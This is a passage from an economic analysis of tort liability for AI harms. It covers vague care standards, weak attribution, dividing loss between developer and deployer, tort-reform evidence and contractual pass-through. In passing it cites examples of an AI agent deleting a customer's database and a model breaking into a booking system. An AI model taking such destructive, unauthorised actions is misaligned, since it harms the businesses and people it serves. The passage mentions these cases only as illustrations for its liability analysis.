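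When the possible standards are spread evenly around the best level of care and victims can trace every accident, a firm overspends on care if the expected harm remaining at that level is more than half the width of the range. Here the remaining harm is 10, and half the width is 1 in the narrow case and 9 in the wide one, so the firm overspends in both. Calfee and Craswell find that underspending is most likely when the best level of care removes nearly all the risk, because the firm then has only a small bill to avoid. For AI, the range could well be wide, because courts have few precedents. But the harm remaining after reasonable care may also be large, because present safeguards are unreliable.

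Damages should be increased to offset weak attribution, but not vagueness. The traditional advice is to divide the harm by the chance of having to pay, which adjusts for both. A developer that spends 9 when the range is wide and half of accidents go untraced has a one-in-four chance of paying, so this advice would quadruple its damages and lead it to spend about 13.5, which is far too much. If damages were only doubled, to make up for the untraced accidents, it would spend 9.3. *Probabilistic Compliance* (Raskolnikov, 2017) uses a different model and also recommends multiplying damages to offset weak detection but not vague law.

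### Paying only for the shortfall

All these figures depend on the assumption that a careless developer pays for all the harm from its accidents, including those that would have happened even if it had met the standard. Marcel Kahan and Mark Grady separately objected that, under the law of causation, the developer often would not have to pay for those accidents. *Legal Error* (Schwartz, 1998) retells Kahan's example of a cricket ground whose fence is lower than the law requires. If a ball injures someone after flying so high that it would have cleared the required fence too, the low fence did not cause the injury, and the owner should not have to pay.

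Under this rule of incremental damages, a developer that falls just short of the standard owes almost nothing, because its small shortfall caused almost no extra harm. Meeting the standard would therefore save it almost nothing. The term −q′L disappears, leaving only the incentive to take too little care.

| Care the law may require ($m) | Accidents traced to the developer | Its care if it pays for all harm ($m) | Its care if it pays only for the shortfall ($m) |
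|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 9 | All | 9 | 9 |
| 8 to 10 | All | 10 | 8.3 |
| 0 to 18 | All | 9.3 | 6.9 |
| Exactly 9 | Half | 9 | 6.1 |
| 8 to 10 | Half | 10 | 6.1 |
| 0 to 18 | Half | 6.3 | 5.0 |

In the last column, vagueness always reduces care if victims can trace every accident. If they can trace only half, even a perfectly clear standard does little to keep care high. A developer that knows the requirement is exactly 9 chooses a care level of only 6.1. Full damages kept care high because a developer that fell just short of the standard faced a large bill.

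Which column fits AI depends on the precaution. Schwartz suggests that courts may apply the incremental rule where they can tell which harm the required care would have prevented, and otherwise often hold a careless injurer liable for all the harm. A missing confirmation prompt is like the fence, since a court can ask whether the prompt would have stopped this deletion. Safety training is more like a car's speed, Schwartz's example of a hard case. Another month of training might make a model less likely to break into a booking system, but nobody may be able to say whether it would have prevented a particular break-in. A court that ignores this difficulty awards full damages, while one that insists on proof may award nothing, which returns the developer to the problem of attribution.

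Some safety decisions are closer to a yes or a no, such as whether to delay a release to fix a known flaw. The developer can't take slightly more care to lower its risk of being found liable, and Schwartz notes that court errors in either direction make compliance less attractive. Suppose a delay costs $6 million and cuts expected harm from $20 million to $10 million. If courts require the delay and never err, the developer delays to avoid an expected bill of $20 million. If they err half the time, it expects to pay $10 million in liability without the delay and $5 million with it. Delaying then saves only $5 million in liability, less than the delay costs, so the developer releases the model. However, courts have to err very often for this to happen, at least about 47% of the time in this example.

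There is little evidence on how often courts err in real cases. In 1998, Schwartz found none on how often courts set the standard of care wrongly or how injurers respond, and concluded that the theory had produced no useful predictions.

### Firms that dislike risk, and firms that are too hopeful

So far we have assumed that the developer cares only about average outcomes. A firm that dislikes risk will pay extra to reduce its chance of a ruinous judgment, and Calfee and Craswell show that under full damages this strengthens the incentive to overspend. In *Does Ambiguity Matter for Ex Ante Regulation and Ex Post Liability?*, Bolt and Espinola-Arredondo (2017) likewise find that managers who are averse to uncertainty invest too much in precaution.

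Nobody has a reliable figure for the chance that a new frontier model will cause a disaster. Economists call this kind of uncertainty ambiguity. In *A Unilateral Accident Model Under Ambiguity*, Teitelbaum (2007) models an injurer who responds to it with optimism or pessimism. As ambiguity grows, a pessimistic injurer generally takes more care and an optimistic one takes less. Under ambiguity, neither strict liability nor negligence generally leads to the right level of care, but Teitelbaum's results suggest that negligence is less sensitive to it. In *Ambiguity and Accident Law*, Chakravarty and Kelsey (2016) also expect negligence to do better when the odds are unknown.

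A clear standard might help when the developer underestimates how dangerous its model is. Suppose it believes the model is half as dangerous as it really is, which affects its calculations exactly as failing to trace half of the accidents would. Under strict liability, it spends 6.1 because it acts on its own estimate. Under negligence with a known standard of 9 and full damages, it still spends 9, because even by its own estimate, spending less would cost it more overall. But if the standard could lie anywhere from 0 to 18, the developer spends only 6.3.

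Franzoni (2021), in *Efficient liability law when parties genuinely disagree*, recommends almost the opposite for an optimistic injurer. Franzoni finds that care follows the injurer's beliefs about the risk under strict liability and the victim's beliefs under negligence. When the injurer thinks the risk is lower than the victim does, Franzoni prefers strict liability with damages above the actual harm. In the example, double damages would exactly cancel the developer's optimism, but to set them, a court would have to know how optimistic the developer had been.

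Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, thinks frontier developers are optimists, and points to overconfidence in a young industry with many venture-backed start-ups, as well as a race for market share. Trout works for an AI insurance company and argues for compulsory insurance, so he has an interest in this conclusion. It is still plausible, because people who expect their models to be very dangerous have less reason to found companies that build them, though some founders say they do expect this.

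### Why firms ask for clear rules

Companies complain a lot about vague law, which is odd if vagueness often leaves their level of care about the same. Baker and Raskolnikov, in *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, offer an explanation that does not assume firms dislike risk. Vagueness costs firms money if regulators and plaintiffs focus on the worst offenders, as they tend to, or if penalties grow with the size of the violation, as some do.

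A developer that spends 9 on care when the law clearly requires 10 falls short by 1. If the requirement is instead equally likely to be 6 or 14, the average is still 10, but the developer either exceeds the requirement by 3 or falls short by 5. The extra 3 brings it no benefit, while the larger shortfall makes a lawsuit more likely or the penalty heavier. Its average shortfall rises from 1 to 2.5. The developer can adjust its care a little, but that recovers only a small part of the loss.

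Under the same model, firms should not mind uncertainty about how often inspectors visit or how large a fine will be, as long as the average stays the same. In support of their account, Baker and Raskolnikov cite a survey by the accounting firm Grant Thornton, which asked 2,580 businesses in 35 jurisdictions whether they would accept higher taxes in exchange for clearer guidance on acceptable tax planning. Three quarters said yes, though their answers did not commit them to paying more.

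A preference for clear rules is about profits and doesn't show that vague rules make firms less safe. Not all AI developers have this preference, either. *Regulating emerging technologies*, an April 2026 preprint on how the EU drafted its code of practice for general-purpose AI, found that smaller firms wanted certainty but larger, more influential developers often preferred the law to stay uncertain. Baker and Raskolnikov allow for one exception, a firm that needs advance approval from a cautious regulator. Such a firm gains from vagueness because the regulator may turn out to think the law requires very little. The preprint has another explanation, which seems closer to what happens in AI. Everyone is equally ill-informed about the technology, but a few companies have a reputation for expertise, which gives them some control over the facts that will determine legal consequences. These companies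 have less reason to fear a standard of "reasonable" care if they expect to help define it.

### Whether vagueness can put private knowledge to use

Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci (2024), in *Differentiation through Legal Uncertainty*, go further and argue that a vague standard can do better than a clear one. They reason that care costs some firms more than others, but a court cannot see each firm's costs, so it sets one standard to suit the average firm. If everyone knows the standard, most firms do exactly what it requires. Firms that could cheaply do more have no reason to, and many firms that find care expensive do more than is worthwhile.

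Suppose that care costing the typical developer $1 costs one developer 50 cents and another $2. If care is measured by what it would cost the typical developer, the best level is 13.1 for the first and 6.1 for the second. If the standard is known to be 9, both choose 9. If it could lie anywhere from 0 to 18, the first chooses 13.5 and the second 6.3, so each comes very close to its own best level without the court learning anything about its costs. Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci call this smoothing. They also describe a second effect, projection, in which a firm that has to guess what is reasonable for the average firm judges partly by its own situation. A firm with low costs therefore expects a stricter standard and takes more care.

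The effect of legal uncertainty depends on how much of it there is. In Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci's worked example, a little uncertainty raises the total cost of accidents because firms overspend to be safe. A moderate amount lowers the cost almost to the ideal, and a lot raises it above its starting level. In the published version, Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci (2026) add that uncertainty worsens incentives for firms with middling costs and improves them for firms with very low or very high costs, so the overall effect depends on the mix of firms.

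It is unclear how much of this argument applies to frontier AI. Developers surely differ in what care costs them, and a court will struggle to observe those costs. But the argument was developed for a large population of injurers, and only a few companies train frontier models. If most of them have moderate costs of care, a vague standard makes matters worse.

A developer may also be weighing the wrong cost. When it delays a model for more testing, part of its loss is market share that goes to a rival. Much of that loss is the rival's gain, so society should not count it in full. In a close race, every developer would find care expensive for this reason, and a vague standard would let all of them take less care.

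In the model, each firm knows how much harm its care prevents, whereas *Regulating emerging technologies* describes an industry in which nobody knows this. Developers can learn more by running tests, but then their knowledge depends on the safety investment that liability is supposed to encourage. Ramakrishnan is troubled by how heavily society relies on frontier developers to discover and understand the risks, and calls liability without regulation "perverse" in some respects.

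Projection looks even weaker. Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci warn that it can fail when people confuse what is legal with what suits them. They say it can also fail when the law penalises "abnormally dangerous" activities, because people whose work is dangerous may come to think of the danger as normal. Both warnings fit a frontier laboratory rather well. A company that trains models able to break into computer systems, and whose competitors do the same, could easily lose its sense of what is abnormal.

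Finally, smoothing depends on firms paying when they fall short. If victims can trace only half the accidents, the two developers in the example choose 9.3 and 4.1 under the vague standard, below their best levels of 13.1 and 6.1. The typical developer drops to 6.3, whereas a clear standard with full damages would have kept it at 9.

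## When several firms could each have prevented the harm

A vague standard of care can distort a developer's spending even when a court could blame no other firm. Most AI products involve at least two firms that could have prevented the harm. Dividing a single loss between them weakens each firm's reason to be careful, even if they all know their shares in advance.

### Why splitting a loss weakens care

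*Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmstrom 1982) analyzes the classic version of this problem, which is how to reward people who produce something together. Suppose two partners split their income equally, and neither can see how hard the other works. An extra hour by either partner brings in $100 and takes effort that the partner values at $60, so the hour is worth working. But the partner would receive only $50 for it, and so doesn't work it. For both to work as hard as they should, each would have to gain the full $100 from an extra hour, but that hour brings in only $100 for the two of them to share.

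No formula for sharing the income avoids this problem. *Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004), a set of lecture notes on Holmstrom's proof, explains why. When income drops, nobody can tell who slacked, so everyone's pay has to fall by enough to deter each of them from slacking. With two partners, total pay would have to fall by about twice as much as income did, which can't happen if the partners always pay out exactly what they earn.

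A court has the same difficulty whenever it can see the loss but can't tell how much of it came from the model and how much from the product built on it. In the invented example of the billion-dollar accident, the total cost, including the harm that remains, is lowest when the developer spends $9 million on care and the deployer spends $4 million. That total is $28 million. If both are strictly liable and split every loss equally, the developer spends $6.1 million, the deployer spends $2.5 million, and the total rises to $29.8 million.

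| Developer's share | Deployer's share | Developer's care ($m) | Deployer's care ($m) | Total cost ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | None | 9 | 0 | 44 |
| 90% | 10% | 8.5 | 0.6 | 35.4 |
| 57% | 43% | 6.5 | 2.3 | 29.7 |
| 50% | 50% | 6.1 | 2.5 | 29.8 |
| 25% | 75% | 4 | 3.3 | 33.1 |
| None | All | 0 | 4 | 109 |

The best split gives the developer 57% of the liability, and the total cost is still 29.7. But the total stays below 30.5 for any developer's share between 40% and 70%, so a court's choice between 50% and 60% makes little difference to safety, though it may matter a lot to the firms. Splitting liability very unevenly, or among more firms, raises the total much more. If the developer, deployer, user and cloud host each pay a quarter, the developer's care falls to 4 and the deployer's to 1.5, and the total for those two firms' flaws rises to 35.5.

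The problem does not arise in two situations. If a court can trace each accident to a flaw in the model or a flaw in the product, each firm can be made to pay in full for the harm its own flaws cause, and each then takes the right amount of care. A company that both trains a model and sells the finished product, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, bears both shares of the liability itself.

Holmstrom's remedy is to drop the requirement that the shares add up to the total. In accident law, that would mean making each firm pay the whole loss, so two firms would together pay twice the loss. The developer would spend $9 million on care and the deployer $4 million, which are the right amounts. But they would also expect to pay $30 million for $15 million of harm, bringing their combined bill to $43 million. They would therefore abandon a product worth $35 million, even though its true cost is only $28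 million. Somebody would also have to receive the extra $15 million. If victims got it, some of them would be better off after an accident than before it.

Carvell, Currie and MacLeod (2009), in *Accidental Death and the Rule of Joint and Several Liability*, point out that, in practice, a court can charge every responsible firm for the full harm only if it can identify them all. When a firm's precautions are hard to observe, a victim may be unable to show that the firm was involved in the accident.

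### When firms have to guess their shares

When allocation is unclear, firms must guess these shares to decide how much care to take. Golding (1982), in *Economic Efficiency of Liability Rules for Joint Torts with Uncertainty*, gives a simple way to think about the guess. If the victim can collect full damages from either firm, and the firm that pays cannot recover anything from the other, each firm's expected share is the probability that the victim sues it.

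If both firms estimate their shares of the liability from the same evidence, and somebody is certain to pay, their expected shares add up to the whole loss. For firms that care only about their average losses, the uncertainty then weakens the incentive to invest in safety no more than a known split would.

When liability is unclear, the shares that the firms expect to bear may not add up to the whole loss. If each firm thinks the other will probably pay and plans for only a quarter of the loss, the total cost is again 35.5. If each expects to bear three quarters, the developer spends 7.7, the deployer spends 3.3, and the total is 28.3, almost the ideal. So unclear allocation can be better for safety than a clear equal split, provided that each firm expects to bear most of the loss.

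It is hard to say which of these cases AI firms resemble. A developer and its customer can each expect the other to be blamed, the developer because of how the customer used the model and the customer because the model was flawed from the start. Each knows its own defence better than the other's, which would tend to make both too optimistic. Trout also argues that frontier developers are overconfident. On the other hand, a 50% chance of a billion-dollar judgment may frighten managers more than a certain bill for half a billion. Golding's results, like the arithmetic here, depend on firms being risk-neutral.

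Joint and several liability can raise the amount both firms should expect to pay, even if neither is mistaken. Kornhauser and Revesz (1998), in *Joint Tortfeasors*, imagine a victim with a $100 claim against two equally blameworthy firms and a 50% chance of winning against each. Under several liability, each firm pays only its own share, so the victim expects to collect $50 and each firm expects to pay $25. Under joint and several liability, a victim who wins against just one firm still collects the full $100. If the two claims succeed or fail independently, the victim gets nothing only when both fail, so the victim expects to collect $75 and each firm expects to pay $37.50.

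In the invented example under strict liability, that change raises the developer's care from 4 to 5.1 and the deployer's from 1.5 to 2.1, and lowers the total cost from 35.5 to 31.7. But joint and several liability adds nothing if the victim always either wins against both firms or loses against both. With AI agents, the same logs may well determine the outcome of both claims.

### A separate standard for each firm

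Negligence can solve the sharing problem without double payment. Landes and Posner (1980), in *Joint and Multiple Tortfeasors*, showed that if courts set the right standard of care for each firm, and the firms know that standard, both will comply regardless of how the law would divide the damages between them.

A numerical example shows how Golding's proof works. Suppose the law requires the developer to spend 9 on care and the deployer to spend 4, and a victim can collect in full from either firm if it falls short. The developer would prefer to fall short only if its spending on care plus its share of the damages came to less than 9, and the deployer only if the same sum came to less than 4. For both to prefer it, their combined costs would have to be less than 13. But if both are at fault, they pay for all the harm between them, so their combined costs equal the total cost of care and harm,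 which can never be lower than 28. At least one firm must therefore be better off complying. If the other then fell short, it would be the only firm at fault and would have to pay for all the harm, so it complies as well.

This argument does not depend on how a court would divide the loss. Two firms could expect completely different divisions and still both take the right amount of care, so uncertainty about the division does not cause the serious harm here that it causes under strict liability.

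But it does matter that a lone careless firm pays for everything. Kornhauser and Revesz use the example of two companies that dump waste in the same landfill. If one company dumps too much and the other is careful, several liability charges the careless company only for its own share of the extra damage. The rest belongs on paper to the careful company, which was not negligent and owes nothing, so the victim bears it. Joint and several liability closes this gap. In the running example, a developer that pays half of the extra harm from its shortfall stops at 6.1, while one that pays for all of it goes on to 9. (With full damages, any share above a quarter would still be enough.)

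Under strict liability, the two rules have the same effect if every firm can pay and the victim is certain to win against all of them. The victim recovers in full under either rule, and neither gives firms the right incentives. For example, if two companies share a landfill that becomes more dangerous with every load of waste, each company pays for part of the extra damage the other causes by adding more.

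Landes and Posner's result assumes that courts never misjudge a firm's care and that firms can predict the standard they must meet. Under those assumptions, no firm would be negligent, so nobody would win a negligence suit against two firms at once. Carvell and colleagues consider the assumptions too strong because joint cases are so common. In a 1992 survey of the 75 largest US counties, 68% of product liability suits named at least two defendants. That share would be surprising if every firm knew what the law required and complied, although being sued does not establish that a firm was at fault.

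Golding finds that when courts make mistakes that are not too large and that firms cannot foresee either, courts can usually still bring about the right care under any way of dividing the loss, by adjusting the standard of care. The way of dividing matters more when firms know things that courts don't. This seems closer to frontier AI, where the developer knows far more about its model's training than any judge will. Golding finds that it can then be better to let the firm that paid recover some of the loss from the other than to make it bear the whole loss. In one version of this rule, courts set each firm's contribution according to how careful it was, so extra care reduces its share as well as the chance of an accident. That helps only if a court can compare a month of safety training at one firm with a confirmation prompt at another.

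### If one of the firms is broke

Joint and several liability also means that a firm may have to pay for harm caused by another firm that has no money. Kornhauser and Revesz find that this improves care if the solvent firm is rich enough. The insolvent firm ignores the damage it does, so the solvent firm should ideally be more careful than usual. It will take that extra care only if it has to pay for all the damage, as it does under joint and several liability.

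The result can reverse when the solvent firm is only moderately rich. Suppose that one company is broke, and that the landfill will cause $60 million in damage if the other company is careful and $100 million if it is not. Being careful costs the solvent company $15 million, and it has $50 million that a court could seize. Under joint and several liability, it loses the whole $50 million either way, so it doesn't spend the $15 million. If it owed only half the damage, it would pay $30 million when careful and $50 million when careless, so it would spend $15 million on care to save $20 million in damages. Kornhauser and Revesz call the result under joint and several liability a domino effect, because one company's insolvency leads the other to behave as if it were insolvent too.

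The domino effect depends on the kind of precaution. A firm that expects to lose all its assets in any accident gains nothing by making the accident smaller, but it can still protect those assets by making an accident less likely. A start-up that builds on a frontier model would therefore have more reason to test the product before launch than to pay for a system that limits the damage after an accident.

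### What happened when US states limited joint and several liability

From the 1980s onwards, most US states restricted joint and several liability, after doctors, businesses and insurers complained that victims were suing wealthy defendants who had done very little wrong. Typically, a victim can now collect full damages from a defendant only if that defendant bears at least half of the blame. The best-known studies found that accidents fell after these changes, whereas they should have risen if joint and several liability keeps firms careful.

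In *First Do No Harm?*, Currie and MacLeod (2006) studied childbirth using birth certificates from 1989 to 2001. Their sample covered about 2.4 million births in states that changed one of four liability rules during those years. They tested whether medical practice changed in a state when its law did, after allowing for differences between counties, each state's own trend, and the mother's age, education and other characteristics.

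Limiting joint and several liability reduced caesarean sections by about 7% and preventable complications, such as excessive bleeding, by about 13%. Complications that doctors could hardly have prevented, such as breech births, did not change. This pattern is consistent with doctors taking more care. The reform had no detectable effect on newborns' health measured straight after birth.

Currie and MacLeod also used an oddity of US law. When a court strikes down a reform, the old rule can apply to cases that began while the reform was in force, so a doctor who expects the ruling has a reason to take less care before it. Preventable complications rose in the year before courts overturned these reforms. New reforms apply only to later injuries, and there was no similar change before they took effect.

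The result for complications is more robust than the result for caesareans. Currie and MacLeod's main estimates include all four legal changes at once. When they examined joint and several liability alone, the drop in complications shrank to about 9%, and the drop in caesareans was no longer statistically significant. The caesarean result also depends on allowing each state its own trend. Only seven states changed this rule during the period, and two of those reversed the change within three years, so the estimates depend heavily on a few states. *Evaluative reports on medical malpractice policies in obstetrics*, a review of this research, describes work by Iizuka on hospital records from 1994 to 2007 that also found fewer preventable complications after the same reform.

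Carvell and colleagues asked the same question about fatal accidents outside medicine. They used all US death certificates from 1981 to 2004 to count accidental deaths, leaving out car crashes, which many other laws affect, and drug overdoses, which rarely lead to lawsuits. Falls, drownings, suffocation and fires caused much of the rest. They compared death rates within each state before and after reform, again allowing each state its own trend.

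Accidental deaths fell by 2.8% to 3.4% after states limited joint and several liability. By these estimates, about 1,400 to 1,700 fewer people a year would have died if every state had done so. The drop was larger, about 4.6%, where a reform was more than five years old, which makes sense if firms need time to learn about a new rule. Deaths fell among young children and people over 65 but not detectably among working-age adults. Carvell and colleagues suggest that landlords and similar owners did more to prevent falls, while employers, who are covered by separate workplace injury laws, changed little.

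They also checked whether something other than the reform could explain the fall in deaths. Car deaths and overdoses did not respond to the reform, and death rates did not start to change in the two years before it. Deaths outside hospitals fell by about as much as deaths overall, so better treatment of injured people is unlikely to explain the fall.

Rubin and Shepherd (2007), however, studied accidental deaths with similar methods and, according to Carvell and colleagues, found no significant change after the reform. Carvell and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to their own decisions to exclude overdoses and allow for state trends. Both decisions are reasonable, especially the first, because overdoses were rising quickly for reasons unrelated to liability. Still, the estimate of about 3% deserves some caution because it depends on such decisions.

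Rubin and Shepherd raise another possible reason for a fall in deaths. If a reform lowers businesses' liability costs, prices may fall, and people can then afford more medicines and safety equipment. People may also be more careful if they expect less compensation. In either case, deaths would fall without any firm spending more on safety, and researchers cannot tell from death certificates who took the extra care. The birth study is stronger on this point because a patient in labour has little control over how a doctor delivers the baby.

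The same studies found the opposite for reforms that reduced the total injurers pay. Deaths rose by about 4.5% where states let injurers deduct what the victim's own insurance had already paid, and preventable complications rose by about 6% where states capped damages for pain and suffering. The effect on safety seems to depend heavily on whether a law lowers the total or only moves it from one injurer to another.

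### Why limiting the rule could increase care

Before the reforms, a patient harmed in a botched delivery could usually collect all the damages from the hospital, which employed the nurses and had the most money. The doctor, who was often not an employee, might pay little. The hospital could sue the doctor for a contribution, but that required a separate case. The reforms limited this rule, so patients had to pursue whoever was most to blame, often the doctor. Insurance covers most of the damages doctors owe, so their main fear is probably for their reputation. A national database that hospitals can search records any payment made on a doctor's behalf.

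In the invented example, this is a move from the top row of the table towards the middle. Suppose victims always collect from the developer because it is the richest firm in the chain, and it never recovers anything from the deployer. The deployer then takes no care, and the total cost is 44. If the law instead makes each firm pay half, the developer cuts its care from 9 to 6.1, but the deployer raises its care from 0 to 2.5, and the total cost falls to 29.8.

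Carvell and colleagues add that several liability gives a wealthy defendant a reason to prove that others were also at fault, since each one it identifies reduces what it owes. Even a firm with no money may then have to appear in court and produce evidence, which is unpleasant enough to encourage some care. An AI developer in the wealthy defendant's position would have more reason to keep good logs of what its customers did with the model than to keep records that show where its own training went wrong.

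Carvell and colleagues say that limiting joint and several liability would instead be expected to cause more accidents when the richest firm is also the best at preventing harm. In the example, splitting liability equally beats putting it all on the developer only because the deployer's flaws would cause $25 million in expected harm if it took no care. If that figure were below about $5 million, the deployer's extra care would no longer make up for the developer's reduced care. For a harm such as a model helping somebody design a weapon, most of the useful precautions are the developer's to take, so the hospital studies are a poor guide.

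One firm's control over the others also matters. According to *The Relevance of Law and Economics for Fire Safety*, economists generally favour joint and several liability where one party can supervise the rest, as a main contractor supervises its subcontractors, and proportionate liability where the parties act independently. A developer can monitor how deployers use its model and cut them off if it runs the model on its own servers, but not if they run it themselves from published weights.

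The result also depends on how the firms' mistakes combine. In the example, the harm from the model's flaws and the harm from the product's flaws add up, and Carvell and colleagues show that basing each party's share on its own contribution works well in that case. The PocketOS deletion was different, because either a model that asked first or a working confirmation step would probably have saved the database. Suppose the loss was $1 million. Either firm could have prevented all of it, so each should face the full $1 million, but an equal split charges each firm half. Carvell and colleagues call such precautions substitutes and find that splitting the damages leads to too little care.

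The reverse holds when one mistake is enough to do nearly all the damage. In their example, a single careless aircraft mechanic can bring down the plane. If two mechanics are careless, each one's mistake adds little to the harm the other's would have caused alone. Splitting the damages equally therefore charges each for more than they added, and both may take too much care. Making the richer party pay for all the damage doesn't solve this, because that party then takes too much care and the other too little. Many failures in AI products are probably more like the deletion, since firms layer safeguards so that one can catch what another misses.

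### Two payment rules that name who pays

Outside the courts, the payments industry has tried two ways of settling in advance who pays when a crime passes through several firms.

In October 2015, Visa, Mastercard and other card networks changed their US rules on counterfeit cards used in shops. Until then, the bank that had issued the card usually bore the loss. Under the new rules, the shop pays if the card has a chip that its terminal can't read, and the bank pays if it never put a chip on the card. This is very close to Landes and Posner's arrangement, because each firm knows exactly what it has to do and bears the entire loss if it alone fails to do it. The arrangement also suits the technology, which works only when the card has a chip and the terminal can read it.

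Shops installed chip terminals in large numbers, and the card networks reported steep falls in counterfeit fraud at those that did. The liability rule gave shops a strong reason to switch, but it wasn't the only cause of these changes. Chips are hard to copy no matter who pays for fraud, and some large retailers had begun to upgrade after earlier data breaches. Criminals also moved to online purchases, where the chip gives no protection, so the fall in counterfeiting overstates the fall in fraud. AI has no precaution as easy to check for as a chip, though a required confirmation before an agent deletes data might come close.

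Britain chose an equal split for a different crime, in which a fraudster tricks people into sending money from their own accounts. Since 7 October 2024, the Payment Systems Regulator has required banks and other payment firms to refund most victims, up to £85,000 per claim. The firm that sent the money and the firm that received it each pay half. Under the earlier voluntary arrangements, the victim's own bank paid most refunds, although the receiving bank had given the fraudster an account. In theory, the receiving bank now has a strong reason to look for fraudsters' accounts, while a sending bank that used to refund its customers in full has less reason than before to stop suspicious payments.

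The clearest measured change is that victims get more of their money back, but this is little evidence of prevention. Total losses to this kind of fraud are a better measure, but they are hard to interpret because the rule took effect nationwide on the same day, leaving no similar group of banks for comparison. Banks also gained new powers to delay suspicious payments that month, and fraudsters can shift to methods the rule does not cover, such as payments abroad.

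## Whether prices and contracts pass liability back to the developer

Courts and legislators decide whom a victim can collect from, but developers and deployers can shift the cost between themselves through prices and contracts agreed before any accident. A deployer that expects to pay for a model's mistakes will offer less for a dangerous model, and a developer that expects to pay for them will charge more. If this pass-through works perfectly, unclear allocation of liability hardly matters for safety, because the developer has the same reason to be careful whichever firm is liable.

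### What has to be true

In the invented example, a developer that is liable for flaws in its model spends $9 million on care, expects to pay $10 million in damages, and must charge $19 million to cover both. If the law makes the deployer liable instead, the deployer would expect to pay $100 million in damages for a model built with no care, but only $10 million for one built with $9 million of care. It would therefore pay up to $90 million more for the careful version, so the developer still spends $9 million on care.

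Prices could also correct the weak incentives that come from splitting a loss. If each firm owes half, the developer saves only 50 cents in damages for every dollar of harm it prevents, but it can charge the deployer for the 50 cents the deployer saves.

Prices and contracts pass liability back to the developer only if the deployer can afford to pay for the harm, knows that it will have to, can see how safe the model is, and can get a lower price or better terms for a less safe one. Hay and Spier (2005), cited in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026), similarly show that for ordinary products, making only the users liable for harm to third parties works perfectly if the users can afford to pay for the harm and everyone can see what the manufacturer spends on safety.

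Many deployers are start-ups that would go bankrupt long before paying a billion dollars in damages, so they have little reason to pay extra for a model that makes the largest losses less likely.

Deployers also have to know that they will pay, because the prices they agree with developers reflect any doubt about that. If victims can trace only a quarter of accidents to anybody, the deployer expects to pay for a quarter of the harm and values the developer's care accordingly. The developer then spends 4, just as it would if it faced a quarter share itself. Nor can the two firms agree to give a victim a claim that the law does not recognise. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out that contracts divide losses between developers and deployers but do nothing for the person harmed. Pass-through may therefore remedy unclear allocation, but it cannot remedy unclear coverage or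 attribution.

When the allocation of liability is unclear, the firms may fail to agree on a contract that shifts it to the developer if each is too optimistic about its own share. Suppose each expects the other to bear three quarters of a $10 million liability. The developer would want $7.5 million to take over the deployer's share, but the deployer would offer only $2.5 million, so they would not reach a deal. Prices would still help a little. The developer would take into account the quarter it expects to pay itself and could charge for the quarter the deployer expects to pay, so it would spend 6.1 on safety, up from 4 but short of 9.

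How much deployers can see depends on the kind of failure. An airline can ask a chatbot a thousand questions and count the wrong answers about refunds, but it cannot find out this way whether an agent will delete a database once in ten million tasks.

Small deployers usually accept a published price and standard terms rather than negotiate. This may not matter much, because they can buy a different model. The share of a safer model's value that goes to the developer matters more.

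### A developer that owes nothing and still invests

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one developer that sells access to several competing deployers, such as travel agencies that want a chatbot for their customers. The chatbot lowers the agencies' costs but sometimes misbehaves, for instance by giving unqualified legal advice to a customer who asks about cancelling a booking. The agencies, rather than the developer, bear all the resulting losses, whether from damage to their reputation or penalties from regulators.

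The developer moves first and decides how much safety training to do. Each agency then negotiates its own access fee. After that, the agencies decide how much more safety training to do with their own data, and finally they compete for customers.

The developer invests in safety because it negotiates the fee afterwards. A safer model is worth more to an agency, and the developer receives a fraction φ of that extra value through the fee, where φ is its bargaining power. If φ is 0.5, the two sides split the gain equally.

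The developer's training suits an agency less well than training on the agency's own data, so n units of it replace only n^ρ units of the agency's own training, where ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how well the developer's training transfers. If ρ is 0.5, 100 units of the developer's training replace only 10 units at each agency, but 200 units across twenty agencies.

Suppose that a unit costs everyone the same, and that the agencies pay a subscription, meaning a fixed fee on top of the cost of running the model. With twenty agencies, the industry as a whole does best if the developer provides 100 units. It provides only 25, because it pays for each unit in full and collects only half of what the agencies save. As a fraction of the industry's best level, the developer's investment is

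φ^(1/(1−ρ)),

which is a quarter when φ and ρ are both 0.5. The formula holds as long as the agencies are still doing some safety training of their own. Together they would gladly pay for more of the developer's training, but each one negotiates alone, over its own fee, after the developer has finished.

Usage-based fees, which developers commonly charge businesses, further reduce the developer's investment in safety. A higher cost per customer puts an agency at a disadvantage against its competitors, so every dollar the developer collects costs the agency more than a dollar. If the twenty agencies sell moderately similar holidays, the developer's investment falls from 25 units to about 15.

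This underinvestment wastes money but does not necessarily make the chatbot less safe. Agencies that do their own training bring the model up to the same level whether the developer provides 25 units or 100. When the developer provides 25, the industry spends 25 units more than it needs to. If the agencies have stopped training, however, the developer's level is final, so weaker bargaining power makes the product less safe.

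The model also implies that heavier penalties for accidents may not increase the developer's investment in safety. As long as the agencies are still training, higher penalties lead them to train more, but the developer's investment doesn't change. This is because the agencies pay the developer for saving them training costs, and the cost of a unit of training doesn't depend on the size of the penalties.

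In an appendix, Tsoy makes the developer liable too. If the law only moves some of the existing liability from the agencies to the developer, nobody's investment or profit changes. The developer charges more to cover its new liability, as the pass-through argument predicts, and it still underinvests. It now saves a dollar in damages for every dollar of harm it prevents, but the agencies can see this and bargain the fee down by half of the saving.

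In this model, investment in safety depends on which harms the law covers, not on which party it holds liable. Adding liability for harm that nobody paid for before encourages investment if safety training can prevent the harm. If training cannot prevent it, the liability works like a tax, which shrinks the business and leaves less reason to invest.

The result depends heavily on the agencies' ability to make up for what the developer leaves out. That is plausible for bad advice about cancellations, but much less so for a model's tendency to break into other companies' systems, which a travel agency has no means of training away. Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks and considers only smaller errors that become steadily rarer with more training data. Tsoy's model therefore does not cover the harms for which developers' care matters most.

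### When a weak rule for deployers lets the developer relax

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) studies a similar pair of firms and finds that a safety rule can make the product less safe. In the model, the firms first agree how to share the revenue, which grows with the safety of the finished product. The developer then does some safety work, and the deployer adds more. Each firm's costs grow with the square of the safety it adds, so each further improvement costs more than the one before.

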